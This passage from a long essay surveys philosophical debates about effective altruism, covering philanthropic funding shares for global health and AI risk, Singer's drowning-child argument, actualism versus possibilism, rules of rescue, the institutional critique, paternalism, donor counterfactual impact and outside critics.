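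The newer health figures come from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The newer AI figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | Global health and development | Risks from advanced AI |
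|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $118 million | $43 million |
| 2025 | Over $400 million, including farm animals | $351 million |
| 2026 | $1 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations | Over $1 billion expected |

The categories do not match exactly. The 2025 health figure includes farm animals, which were counted separately in 2017, at 10 per cent, and the later AI figures cover technical safety, security and building the field. Even so, AI's share has clearly grown, from 15 per cent to roughly a third of the 2025 total. Across effective giving as a whole, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that about half the money goes to global health, 30 per cent to reducing global catastrophic risks (up from about 20 per cent in 2024) and 10 per cent to animal welfare.

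Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes in the 2025 letter that the organization has historically tried to equalize marginal returns, so that the last dollar does about as much good in one area as in another. It did this within causes but only "sometimes" across them. To equalize returns between bednets and AI safety, a funder would have to compare the good each does, and Mogensen doubts anyone can make that comparison.

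## What givers owe: sacrifice, future failings and the child nearby

Even a donor who knows which charity does the most good has to decide how much to give it, and whether giving less would be wrong. Most philosophical writing on this starts from a case in Singer's 1972 essay. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He can pull the child out but will muddy his clothes, and almost everyone agrees that he must do it. Singer explains this with the principle that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Deaths from hunger and disease are bad, and people in rich countries can prevent some of them by giving money. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference how far away the victims live, so he concludes that people in rich countries ought to give.

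Someone who has just paid $3,500 to prevent a death from malaria could pay another $3,500 to prevent another, and the principle would apply again. It stops applying only when the next gift would require her to sacrifice something comparable in importance to a child's life, and by then she would be poor. Sinclair (2024), in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, remarks that the principle is far less compelling than the case it is meant to explain. An alternative is to drop the principle and argue that a donor's situation resembles the pond case in every way that matters, as Peter Unger more or less did in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996).

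Any argument from the pond leaves open how much a person must give in total, whether her gifts have to go where they do the most good, and when she has done her duty. A person can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. A millionaire who sends $5,000 a year to the best malaria charity may give too little, even though she chose the charity well. It is not obvious whether a nurse has done her duty if she gives a fifth of her salary, which is plenty, to a charity that achieves nothing.

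### How much, and when it is enough

Demands as large as Singer's may put people off, though Sachs finds "no solid basis" for believing that they would be counterproductive. Berg notes that Sachs cites very few studies in support. With so little evidence, Sachs can conclude only that large demands have not been shown to backfire, not that they work. Giving What We Can's success in presenting giving as an opportunity does not settle the matter either, because it concerned the wording of a request, not its size.

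Anyone choosing a standard of giving to recommend in public needs to know how much a higher standard would discourage people. Suppose, with invented figures, that of 100 people earning $50,000 each, fifty would meet a standard of 5 per cent but only ten would meet a standard of 20 per cent. The lower standard would raise $125,000 and the higher one $100,000. If fifteen people met the higher standard, it would raise $150,000 and be the better one to recommend. Singer reasons in roughly this way in *The Life You Can Save* (2009), where he proposes a standard based on how much people would give in response. But what a person ought to give is a different question from what it is useful to tell her to give. If she owes 20 per cent, the fact that this standard discourages other people does not excuse her from giving it.

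According to Berg, Barry and Lawford-Smith think that satisfying a duty to assist depends on what a person puts in (her time, energy and so on), whether she intends to help, and whether she succeeds, meaning that she chooses reasonably efficient means. The nurse puts in a great deal and intends to help, but she does not choose reasonably efficient means. A billionaire who saves a life with a minute's income has put in almost nothing. The intention condition is perhaps the most open to doubt. If a businessman pays for bednets purely to impress a client, one could say that he has done what he owed but deserves no credit for it.

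The condition about success matters most for effective altruists, and it requires only some degree of efficiency. A donor could apparently meet it by giving to a charity that does a tenth as much good as the best one. Anyone who thinks she should have chosen the best one needs a further argument.

### Sally's $500

A person working out what she owes may also know that she will not follow through on her good intentions. In *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*, Timmerman asks whether that changes what she ought to do now. Philosophers have debated the question since a 1976 paper by Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith), but Timmerman says effective altruists had overlooked it. Possibilists hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life, even if she will not complete the series. Actualists hold that she ought to choose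 the act now under her control that would lead to the best result, given how she would actually behave afterwards.

Timmerman's main example is Selfish Sally, who has $500. She can buy a non-refundable concert ticket today, or keep the money until tomorrow and then either buy the ticket or give the $500 to a charity that would save three lives. If she keeps the money, she will buy the ticket tomorrow. Nothing would prevent her from giving, but she would choose not to, and no resolution she makes today would change that. Knowing all this, she buys the ticket today.

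A possibilist says that Sally acts wrongly today, because the best thing she can do is keep the money and then give it. An actualist disagrees, because Sally cannot ensure today that she will save the three, and by tomorrow she will have no money left. On this view, she never has a duty to save them. Timmerman objects that this excuses her because of her own rotten character. Actualism can even require the selfish act. Suppose the three would die more painfully if she bought the ticket tomorrow instead of today. Actualists must then say she ought to buy it today, and presumably they cannot criticize her for doing so, although she could easily have saved all three.

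Possibilism gives a bad result in another version of the case. Suppose the profits will save two lives if Sally buys the ticket today but none if she buys it tomorrow. Actualism tells her to buy it today. Possibilism still tells her to keep the money because she could then save three people, even though she would actually buy the ticket tomorrow and save no one. To make the result worse, Timmerman suggests replacing the two lives with a billion and the three with a billion and one.

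His own hybrid view uses two senses of "ought". Sally is morally obligated, as possibilists hold, to keep the money and save three people, and others can blame her if she doesn't. But she has most practical reason today to do the best thing she can now ensure, which is to buy the ticket and save two. Buying it is morally wrong, but it stops her from doing something worse tomorrow.

Timmerman thinks effective altruists need this view because they currently switch between the other two. When critics say effective altruism demands too much, its defenders reply as actualists. Singer accepts that effective altruists may keep some modest comforts, since giving them up would probably be counterproductive, and he advises people whose sacrifices make them bitter to reconsider. He told Timmerman that he favours actualism. MacAskill tells readers to look for work that makes them happy, because unhappy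 people burn out and achieve less. When critics say effective altruism permits too much, its defenders reply as possibilists. If someone kills animals for a fur coat and then gives enough to animal charities to offset the deaths, they object that this person could have given the money and gone without the coat. They also tell donors not to favour charities close to their hearts, although some donors would lose the will to give if they followed this advice.

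Effective altruists would find it awkward to accept either actualism or possibilism consistently. Timmerman imagines Pete, who will spend his millions on blood diamonds unless he gambles them away in Las Vegas this weekend. Actualism obliges him to gamble, even though he could do more good with the money. Possibilism might oblige a donor to invest all her money so that she could give it away on her deathbed, even if she knew she would give nothing when the time came. On the hybrid view, a donor who would otherwise lose heart should in practice give to the charity she loves, though she is obliged to give to a better one.

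The charge of inconsistency seems to me the weakest part of this argument. MacAskill could criticize giving from the heart on purely actualist grounds if he believes most donors would keep giving after they switched, because an actualist can make predictions about what donors would do. Burnout is also a doubtful example, because an exhausted person may be unable to carry on, and possibilists only ask for what a person can do.

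The hybrid view has its own difficulties. On this view, Pete should still go to Las Vegas in practice, and the only difference is that he is to blame. Morality also remains just as demanding, since people are still obliged to do the best they can over their whole lives. Someone who thought that obligation excessive has little reason to be satisfied with gentler practical advice.

### Leaving the child

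Singer's case persuades people because leaving the child would be monstrous. Yet very similar reasoning seems to imply that one sometimes must leave the child. Suppose rescuing the child would cost the man $6,000, and a malaria charity saves a life for every $3,000 it receives. If distance makes no difference and more lives count for more, he should walk on and send the charity his $6,000, which would save two lives.

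In *The callousness objection*, Mogensen (2019) tries to preserve both the intuition that our obligations to donate to effective life-saving charities are as strong as the obligation to save the child in the pond, and the intuition that one should not let the child drown, even to save more people through donations.

These intuitions look incompatible. If the obligations to save one nearby child and one distant child are equally strong, the man should donate when the donation would save two. One way to keep both intuitions is to distinguish two meanings of "strong". The man may have to give up just as much for distant children as for the child in the pond, and the child in the pond may still come first when he cannot help them all. That position is consistent, but it is hard to say what gives the nearby child priority. The reason must apply when the obligations conflict, without increasing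 the sacrifice he must make when they don't. It is also unclear whether the nearby child should still come first if the donation would save twenty children, or two thousand.

In *Overriding Virtue*, Chappell (2019) holds that our reasons to help people favour saving many far away over a few nearby, other things being equal. His main opponent is Michael Slote, who bases our obligations on empathy. Slote discusses miners trapped underground, whose rescue would use up the money for safety equipment that would save more miners later. Slote thinks that a person who prefers to buy the equipment shows a lack of empathy. Chappell answers that empathy is open to criticism, since people might turn out to feel naturally more of it for their own race. He also asks what self-interested people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Suppose, for example, that a rescue would save 5 miners and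 the equipment 20, out of 1,000. Someone equally likely to be any of the thousand would choose the equipment, because it gives her a 2 per cent chance of being saved instead of 0.5 per cent.

Chappell therefore proposes a neglected virtue, abstract benevolence, which is the disposition to let global moral reasons override or redirect our natural inclination to help whoever is most conspicuous when others need help more. It is a virtue for imperfect people, because an ideally good person would feel the needs of distant strangers just as strongly and have no such bias to correct. Chappell borrows the ideal from Bertrand Russell, who thought the ability to be moved by statistics was both rare and important.

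He prefers overriding sympathy to redirecting it. Someone who walks past a homeless shelter on her way to donate to a better charity abroad should feel torn, because the people she passes still have a claim on her sympathy, even though she is right to help the others. Two £20 notes are interchangeable, so nobody feels torn between them, but one person's interests do not replace another's.

Chappell denies that Dickens's Mrs Jellyby, who neglects her children for the sake of philanthropy in Africa, is an objection to his view. She fails as a parent, he says, and his view concerns only what we do for strangers once we have met our special obligations. The reply is sensible, but it limits what he has shown about the pond. He doubts that we owe anything special to neighbours or fellow citizens, and says that if we do, we must meet that obligation too before beneficence begins. Coming across a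 child in danger may create another such obligation. If so, the man must save the child first, and abstract benevolence can guide only what he does afterwards. The case of choosing between safety policies for a mine does not settle whether he has this obligation.

### Pummer's rules of rescue

Pummer defends duties to help effectively in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) without relying on consequentialism. He distinguishes requiring reasons, which tend to make an act a duty, from permitting reasons, which can make it permissible to do something else without making that a duty. If you can save a stranger's life without any sacrifice, you must. If you would lose your legs, that loss is a permitting reason strong enough to make the rescue optional.

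This explains how people can be free not to help but still be required to help well if they do. Suppose you can save either one or both of two strangers, and either choice requires the same great sacrifice. You may save neither, because the sacrifice is so great. But you may not save only one, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. According to Violetta Igneski's review of *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer concludes that we can be required to save the greater number rather than the smaller, even when we are permitted to save no one. In 2016 he argued similarly that a person who may keep her money must, if she gives it to charity, give it where it does the most good. MacAskill left this conditional duty out of his definition of effective altruism.

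It has the odd consequence that, if saving one is wrong and saving nobody is not, someone unwilling to save both seems to have a moral reason to stay at home. Pummer replies that saving one is permissible if she is not going to save both, and that a wrong act can deserve praise. Like Timmerman, he takes account of what a person will actually do without letting it excuse everything.

As Sinclair sets it out, his case for a duty to donate has three premises. People in life-threatening poverty give us requiring reasons, just as the child in the pond does. These reasons add up, so the reasons to save more people outweigh the reasons to save fewer. Our permitting reasons, though real, are too weak to cancel all the resulting duties.

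Pummer supports the first premise with cases that differ in one respect at a time. In one, a hiker learns from her phone that a boulder is rolling towards a stranger on the other side of a wall, and she can pay to send a bulldozer into its path. It seems to make no difference whether the stranger is 10 feet or 1,000 miles away, or whether many others could help but will not. Pummer concludes that a significant proportion of us must spend at least 10 per cent of our time and money helping others, and that those who give exactly 10 per cent must use it in the most cost-effective way. He does not think we must give everything, because the sacrifices add up over a lifetime and give us stronger reasons to stop.

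The figures of $6,000 and $3,000 for the pond and the charity are Pummer's. He thinks the man must leave the child and save two people through the charity, unless some special permission or constraint applies. Igneski disagrees and expects many readers to do the same. That disagreement is awkward for a book that builds so much on common intuitions about cases. Pummer does allow an exception when a donation has very little chance of saving the greater number, but as Igneski points out, this does not explain our reluctance when the donation is sure to work. His earlier essay, *Saving the Many or the Few* (Pummer 2022), was more hesitant. It ends by imagining one stranger who looks into your eyes while drowning and three anonymous strangers far away, and leaves open whether you must save the one.

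An objection about risk might justify saving the one. Muñoz, in another review of *The Rules of Rescue*, compares giving Alan a 99 per cent chance of rescue with picking two people at random from ten billion and giving them a 99 per cent chance of both being rescued. Pummer favours the lottery, which will almost certainly save more lives. But before the draw, Alan stands to gain 99 percentage points, while each of the ten billion stands to gain about one chance in five billion. Some philosophers would choose Alan because they think that we should compare what each person stands to gain at the time of choice, and that no number of tiny gains can outweigh a very large one.

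Much charity resembles the lottery. If $6,000 worth of bednets saves two out of 2,000 children, it raises each child's chance of survival by only a tenth of a percentage point, whereas rescuing the child in the pond raises that child's chance by almost 100 points. Muñoz thinks Pummer owes an answer, because Pummer is open to limits on adding up small gains.

This solution has some unwelcome implications. It can favour saving the trapped miners over saving a larger number who will die later, if nobody yet knows which miners those will be. Pummer also describes a problem for limits on addition. Suppose you can spare one person intense pain, many people moderate pain, or a great many people mild pain. If moderate pains can outweigh an intense one and mild pains can outweigh moderate ones, but mild pains can never outweigh an intense one, then whichever option you choose, you should have chosen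 another. Defenders of the limits reply that the comparisons may change when all three options are available.

Sinclair instead attacks the premise that distant poverty gives us the same kind of reason as the child in the pond. He agrees with Pummer that distance alone makes no difference, but he thinks it matters whether a person has engaged with the victim's plight, because failing to help would then show a disregard for the victim's basic worth. In one example, George dials a wrong number in New York and reaches Roman in Massachusetts, who collapses during the call. George does wrong if he does not call an ambulance, although Roman is far away. In another, a cyclist on his way to work does not notice a five-year-old who has slipped through a broken school gate and is about to fall into the river. The child is close by, but the cyclist's failure is not like leaving the child in the pond,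 even if he has warned the authorities for years that such an accident would happen. Sinclair thinks donors are usually more like the cyclist, because they know that people are dying of poverty but are rarely aware of any particular person.

One objection is that failing to notice can itself be wrong, as when an abusive parent does not think to check on a child in the bath. Sinclair accepts this about parents, because we expect them to pay attention to their children. But he argues that we could say the same about strangers only with a theory of how far our responsibility for them extends, and Pummer had hoped to defend effective altruism without one.

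But Sinclair's proposal has its own uncomfortable result. A woman moved by statistics, as Russell hoped people could be, has presumably engaged with distant suffering more than a neighbour who turns the page. She would then seem to owe more than he does because she cares more, and he could avoid the duty by continuing not to look. Sinclair allows that the neighbour may do a different kind of wrong from leaving the child in the pond, but does not say what it would be.

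## Politics, power and the difference one donor makes

Critics had argued for years before the 2019 book that effective altruists neglect changes to the political and economic institutions that keep people poor. Philosophers call this the institutional critique. Singer's example has a similar gap, since it describes a man acting alone and leaves out why a pond where children play has no fence.

In "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", a 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, Amia Srinivasan wrote that the movement does not address "the deep sources of global misery", including international trade and finance, debt, imperialism and war. A later paper, *Actually Helping Some Poor People*, defends her complaint. Iason Gabriel's *Effective Altruism and its Critics* (2016) described resistance from activists and aid providers who thought the movement overlooked equality, urgency and rights.

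Jennifer Rubenstein's *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* distinguishes two complaints about effective altruism. The first is that charity evaluators favour health programmes and cash transfers because the effects of political campaigns are harder to measure. Rubenstein thinks effective altruists can answer this fairly easily, by giving more weight to doing the most good and less to being certain of doing some. The second complaint, the harder one to answer, is that effective altruists see the world in terms of individual needs and welfare and pay little attention to power. Singer, for instance, wrote that making the rich richer isn't clearly bad if the poor get no poorer, since the rich can then give more. Rubenstein replies that we should ask whether extreme wealth lets some people dominate others politically.

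### Gabriel and McElwee on political neutrality

Gabriel returned to the subject in the 2019 book. In *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, Gabriel and McElwee (2019) argue from the movement's own standards:

1. Against global poverty, effective altruists tend to favour narrow practical projects, which offer low value with high confidence.
2. Quite probably, some political projects offer medium value with medium confidence and are better in expectation.
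3. Effective altruists cannot reject these projects just for being uncertain, because they support work against human extinction, which offers high value with low confidence.
4. The likeliest explanation is a preference for political neutrality, which is understandable but mistaken.

Some invented figures show how this could work for a donor with $1 million.

| Project | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected lives saved |
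|---|---|---|---|
| Health programme | 95% | 200 | 190 |
| Political campaign | 10% | 5,000 | 500 |
| Work against extinction | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 |

A donor who funds the health programme and the work against extinction without considering the campaign needs a reason for leaving it out. The campaign would save more lives in expectation than the health programme if its chance of success is above 3.8 per cent, but at 1 per cent it would save only 50. No trial can establish the campaign's chance of success, so the comparison depends heavily on political judgement.

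The inference to political neutrality is open to doubt. In the 2017 members' survey, 41 per cent named extreme poverty as a top priority and 16 per cent named AI. Perhaps cautious people chose poverty and people more willing to take risks chose AI, in which case few individuals apply a double standard. That explanation does not apply to Open Philanthropy, which funded both kinds of work.

Gabriel and McElwee conclude that the movement should rely less on technology to reduce global poverty and take political remedies more seriously. *Systemic change*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their conclusion and objects that changes to a whole civilization need not be political.

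### An in-house dispute?

MacAskill replies in his own chapter that effective altruists are open to political work and already do some. They have funded groups that promote freer migration from poor countries to rich ones, a charity that campaigns for better voting systems, and criminal justice reform. They have also lobbied retailers to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Whether they have missed a better political project is, he says, "an in-house dispute" about how to do the most good.

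He considers one candidate, a campaign for an international law against buying natural resources from dictatorships. He thinks it is astronomically unlikely to succeed, and that even a successful campaign would take decades, by which time there will probably be much less extreme poverty.

MacAskill's examples answer the charge that effective altruists ignore politics altogether. They are a weaker answer to Gabriel and McElwee's claim, which is about global poverty, because only the migration work has much to do with poverty abroad. In 2017 Open Philanthropy spent $10 million on criminal justice reform and another $10 million on a mix of causes that included land use, migration and economic policy. Together these made up about 7 per cent of its spending, compared with 42 per cent for global health and development. MacAskill also doesn't estimate the resource campaign's chances of success,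 although his case against it depends on them.

Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that every plausible version of the critique is consistent with the movement's core commitments. If the evidence shows that political reform would do the most good, effective altruists should work for reform. Critics who want us to pursue reform even when it has almost no chance of success must deny that our reasons to join an effort weaken as its chances fall. Berkey adds that reform takes so long that it would mostly help people other than today's poor, so respect for today's poor cannot require us to put it first. He also rejects the claim that giving ignores injustice, arguing in *Effective Altruism, Global Justice, and Individual Obligations* (2016) that the global poor are unjustly disadvantaged and that effective giving is at least one appropriate response.

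Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, goes further, using a version of Singer's story that includes the missing fence. Hundreds of children are drowning in a lake while volunteers build a fence around it. You can join the builders, where your help will make no difference, or you can be a lifeguard and save several children. Freiman thinks you should spend all your volunteering hours as a lifeguard. So he rejects even the moderate view that some of our charitable effort must go to root causes.

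The philosopher Brian Leiter argued that if all of Singer's followers gave their money and time to radical politics, they would do more good than charity does. Freiman answers that what one person should do depends on what others will actually do. For example, the fact that we would starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon is no reason for one person not to become one.

Freiman stipulates that an extra builder makes no difference, but a real volunteer rarely knows that. Suppose the fence needs 100 builders and will save 500 children, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that exactly 99 other people turn up. Volunteering then saves ten children in expectation, which may be more than a lifeguard would save. Freiman accepts that effective altruists should build in a case like this. The remaining dispute is about how often political work resembles it.

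Berkey and Freiman defend the movement's principles, but its researchers could still apply them badly. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019), Broi turns the critique to the researchers' methods. He starts from Dietz's *Effective altruism and collective obligations*, which revives the complaint that the movement is too individualistic. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose between projects A and B. If both choose A they achieve 2 units of good, if both choose B they achieve 1, and if they split they achieve nothing. When both choose B, each does the most good possible given the other's choice, but together they achieve half of what they could have. Broi replies that real donors can talk to each other, and that anyone who wants to do the most good has reason to.

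He then changes the value of splitting to 0.6. B is now like an ordinary charity, because the first contribution does 0.6 units of good and the second adds only 0.4. A is like a political reform. It achieves nothing unless both donors contribute, and 2 units if they do. Effective altruist researchers usually assume that each extra dollar given to a cause does less good than the one before, and advise donors to take the easiest gains first. If Alice and Bob follow this advice, they will both fund B and may never notice what A could achieve.

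Chappell attributes the dispute to disagreement about particular cases rather than to bias. He expects that large funders would pay for a reform if they had good evidence for it, and that small donors would organize to join in. Broi leaves open whether any such reform exists. He also concedes that when nobody knows how much money a reform needs, the expected benefit of each extra dollar may shrink after all. Broi's argument identifies a possible blind spot but doesn't show that effective altruists have missed anything.

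### What members of a group owe

Collins, in *Beyond Individualism* (2019), argues that citizens have duties that leave less room for effective altruism. She calls a group a collective if its way of reaching decisions is distinct from those of its members. States are collectives, and they have heavy duties because they have made treaties, profited from colonialism and done great harm. Each member must use her role to push the state towards doing its duty, and must play any part the state assigns her in doing it.

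These membership duties don't depend only on results. Collins imagines a citizen who votes and campaigns for a good candidate, although the candidate's evil rival is almost certain to win. She compares the citizen's place in the state to Huckleberry Finn's respect for his friend Jim, a slave whom Huck sometimes treats as someone's property. Huck's respect is to his credit even when it doesn't change what he does. Collins thinks a citizen who does her part is likewise something right about a state, even when the state does wrong.

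The comparison makes it plausible that the citizen's vote has some value, but not that it has enough to compete with saving a life. Freiman describes a surgeon, Harriet, who operates without charge. If she takes time off to study the candidates and vote, a patient will die and the election result will be the same. Collins could agree that Harriet should operate, because she says only that neither kind of duty should always take priority. Freiman discusses only the duty to help others, and sets aside duties to take part in political life or avoid complicity in injustice. Collins's membership duties are closer to those, so Freiman's argument mostly doesn't address them.

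Her other argument applies even to people who only want to do the most good. Two hunters can each hunt stags or rabbits. If both hunt stags, they produce 10 units of wellbeing in total. If both hunt rabbits they produce 6, and if they choose differently they produce 3. A hunter who cares about the total should hunt stags only if she thinks the other is more than 30 per cent likely to do so. Collins concludes that people have a duty to signal that they are willing to cooperate, since otherwise everyone may settle for rabbits. An effective altruist can easily accept this argument, which is close to Broi's advice that donors should talk to each other.

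### Nets or cash

Donors also have power over the people they help. In *Benevolent giving and the problem of paternalism*, Saunders-Hastings (2019) argues that some attempts to promote people's welfare are objectionably paternalistic, meaning that donors make decisions that belong to the recipients. A charity that gives a family bednets rather than cash decides for the family what it needs. GiveWell had already acknowledged this worry about nets in *Giving cash versus giving bednets* (2012).

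Saunders-Hastings bases the objection to paternalism on the importance of social and political relations in which people respect each other's ability to run their own lives. Donors endanger that respect when they act as if entitled to pursue their own idea of the good as far as possible. She says donors should at least count how good relations contribute to welfare. If such relations also matter in themselves, donors must weigh them against welfare.

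*Where should antipaternalists donate?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends giving nets rather than cash by arguing that most of the people nets protect are children. That helps only a little, because parents normally decide for their children, so a donor who chooses nets still overrules the parents. The post's stronger reply is that if nets do far more good per dollar than cash, only someone who gives enormous weight to avoiding paternalism would choose cash.

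Berg replied that the charge of paternalism seems to count against most charitable giving, though she acknowledged that Saunders-Hastings gives some reasons why it may be especially pressing for effective altruists. A food bank that gives out tins is paternalistic too. But the objection is no weaker because it applies to many charities, and effective altruists may be particularly tempted to ignore it because they try to maximize.

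Giving cash doesn't remove the donor's power, because the donor still decides who gets it. In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich ask whether philanthropists should follow the democratic principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it.

### The hidden zero

Whatever donors choose, they usually assume that their money adds to what a charity can do. In *The hidden zero problem*, Budolfson and Spears (2019) break the good done by a donated dollar into three factors:

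good per dollar donated = (change in good ÷ change in activity) × (change in activity ÷ change in budget) × (change in budget ÷ change in donation)

Suppose a charity prevents one death for every 700 nets it distributes, and each net costs $5. The first two factors are then 1/700 and 1/5, so every extra $3,500 in the budget prevents one death. A $3,500 gift therefore prevents a death only if it increases the budget by the full $3,500.

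A donation to a charity may not increase the charity's budget. Suppose the charity needs $10 million and a foundation has promised to pay whatever other donors do not. If they give $4 million, the foundation gives $6 million. If someone gives another $3,500, the foundation gives $3,500 less and the budget stays at $10 million, so the gift prevents no deaths through this charity, however good the charity is. If the foundation instead covers 60 per cent of any gap, the same gift reduces its grant by $2,100 and adds $1,400 to the budget. The cost of preventing a death then rises from $3,500 to $8,750.

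The donor's real effect depends on what the foundation does with the money it saved. The last column of the table covers the case where the foundation spends that money on something half as good as nets.

| Share of any gap the foundation fills | Added to the charity's budget | Deaths the charity prevents | Total good, in deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,500 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | $1,400 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
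| All | $0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the foundation spends its savings on something as good as nets, the total is always 1, and the donor's only mistake is how she describes what she did. If the money never leaves a billionaire's account, the last row falls to zero. Budolfson and Spears add that a donation could even do harm if the foundation spent its savings on something harmful. A funder that tries to equalize returns across its grants, as Coefficient Giving says it has sometimes done, should have another use for the money that is about as good. Balfour pointed out that the chapter considers only global health and wondered whether causes such as animal welfare have equally rich backers.

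The problem is realistic. When the book appeared, individuals were giving over $90 million a year to GiveWell's top charities, by MacAskill's figures, and the foundation Good Ventures had potential assets of $14 billion, enough to replace all of those donations for 150 years. Large funders have also closed funding gaps before. Broi's example is mass vaccination, much of which the Gates Foundation paid for.

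Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell $350 million for 2022, as Chappell notes, and in 2026 GiveWell announced a commitment of $1 billion. We can't tell from these totals whether the last factor is zero. If a funder gives a fixed sum, other donors' money still adds to the charity's budget until the charity has all it can use. A funder cancels out other donors' gifts only if it would have given more had they given less.

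Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, also criticise charity evaluators for predicting what the next dollar will do from what the last ones did, which they call "myopic marginalism". They accept that this works for bednets but argue that it fails when benefits appear only once enough effort has been made. A farmer who cannot move a rock alone would be foolish to conclude that hiring two workers is pointless. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had given it up. An evaluator who measured the first few years of a campaign against it would have seen almost no benefit.

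Côté and Steuwer say that evaluators could, in principle, use the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which people might join. If it takes two farmers to lift a rock, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds one lifted rock, so averaging over both orders gives each farmer half the credit. Evaluators almost never know enough to do this for real charities. Côté and Steuwer therefore want them to admit that they cannot identify the best charities as precisely as they would like.

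Dividing the credit also doesn't tell a donor whether to give. If the other farmer stays at home, one farmer's effort won't lift the rock. A donor to a campaign still has to estimate whether enough others will join.

### Critics from outside

Berg thought the book had missed an opportunity by including so few of the movement's critics. She noted that Gabriel and McElwee criticize how effective altruists pursue their priorities but don't question whether those priorities are good.

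Alice Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) is more hostile. She wrote it after a 2020 meeting in Miami where animal advocates described losing funding because of effective altruism. Of the eight farmed-animal groups that Animal Charity Evaluators recommended in 2019, she counts six that mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming and two that wanted to change the system. She fears that the favoured reforms may help factory farming survive, though she allows that they may hasten its end.

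Crary grants that effective altruists can partly answer the institutional critique by taking political action more seriously, but she thinks their whole picture of morality is wrong. They judge actions by the value of their consequences, assessed from no particular point of view, while she holds that only people with a developed moral sensitivity can see what matters in a situation. She also denies that there is a single quantity of good to maximize, so when justice sometimes requires us to give people what we owe them instead of promoting wellbeing, she does not think the result is morally worse. She calls the movement a case of "moral corruption", meaning a distorted way of thinking that sincere people can fall into.

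If Crary is right, Gabriel and McElwee's argument fails along with MacAskill's, because both compare the expected value of politics with that of health programmes. But Crary also appeals to effectiveness when she says that only efforts informed by an understanding of capitalism have a chance of being "more than accidentally effective" against factory farms. Effective altruists can ask for evidence to support this prediction about results.

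None of the article's 41 notes cites the 2019 book. In 2023 Crary, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen edited *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, which has seventeen chapters by philosophers and activists, eleven of them about animals. Weltman found that it barely engages with the 2019 book either, and doesn't mention Gabriel's 2016 article, which anticipates some of its objections. He thinks many of the objections are important but poorly argued. One contributor argues that only people who know how activism works in Black communities can judge how effective it is there. As Weltman says, it is unclear whether she rejects the aim of being effective or believes that her own work is more effective than the movement's funders realize. He also notes that the collection doesn't discuss how effective altruists help people alive today, which is the subject of most of the 2019 book.

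Chappell responds to critics who say that effective altruists cannot recognize the need for systemic change. He argues that if the evidence as a whole suggests that working for such change is the better bet, effective altruism recommends it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no basis for preferring it. He also rejects the editors' inference that supporting structures that cause suffering must undermine the attempt to do the most good, because even democracy causes some suffering and the alternatives are worse. Syme had already tried to answer the first argument in *Charity vs. revolution* (2019) by restating the socialist objection and defending it against the charge of vagueness.

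In her foreword to the 2023 collection, Srinivasan says that political critics should look at what a movement does as well as what it says about itself. Chappell answers that denouncing effective altruism has effects too, and that if saving a life costs $5,000, a critic who talks one person out of giving $50,000 a year is responsible for about ten deaths a year. *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the contributors for never seriously comparing the harms they describe with the gains to others.

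Chappell, however, leaves aside how accurately the critics describe the actual movement, because he thinks the question has little philosophical interest. But it matters a good deal to an animal charity that has lost its funding. To answer the charity's complaint, someone would have to compare what it would have achieved with what the groups that got the money achieved.
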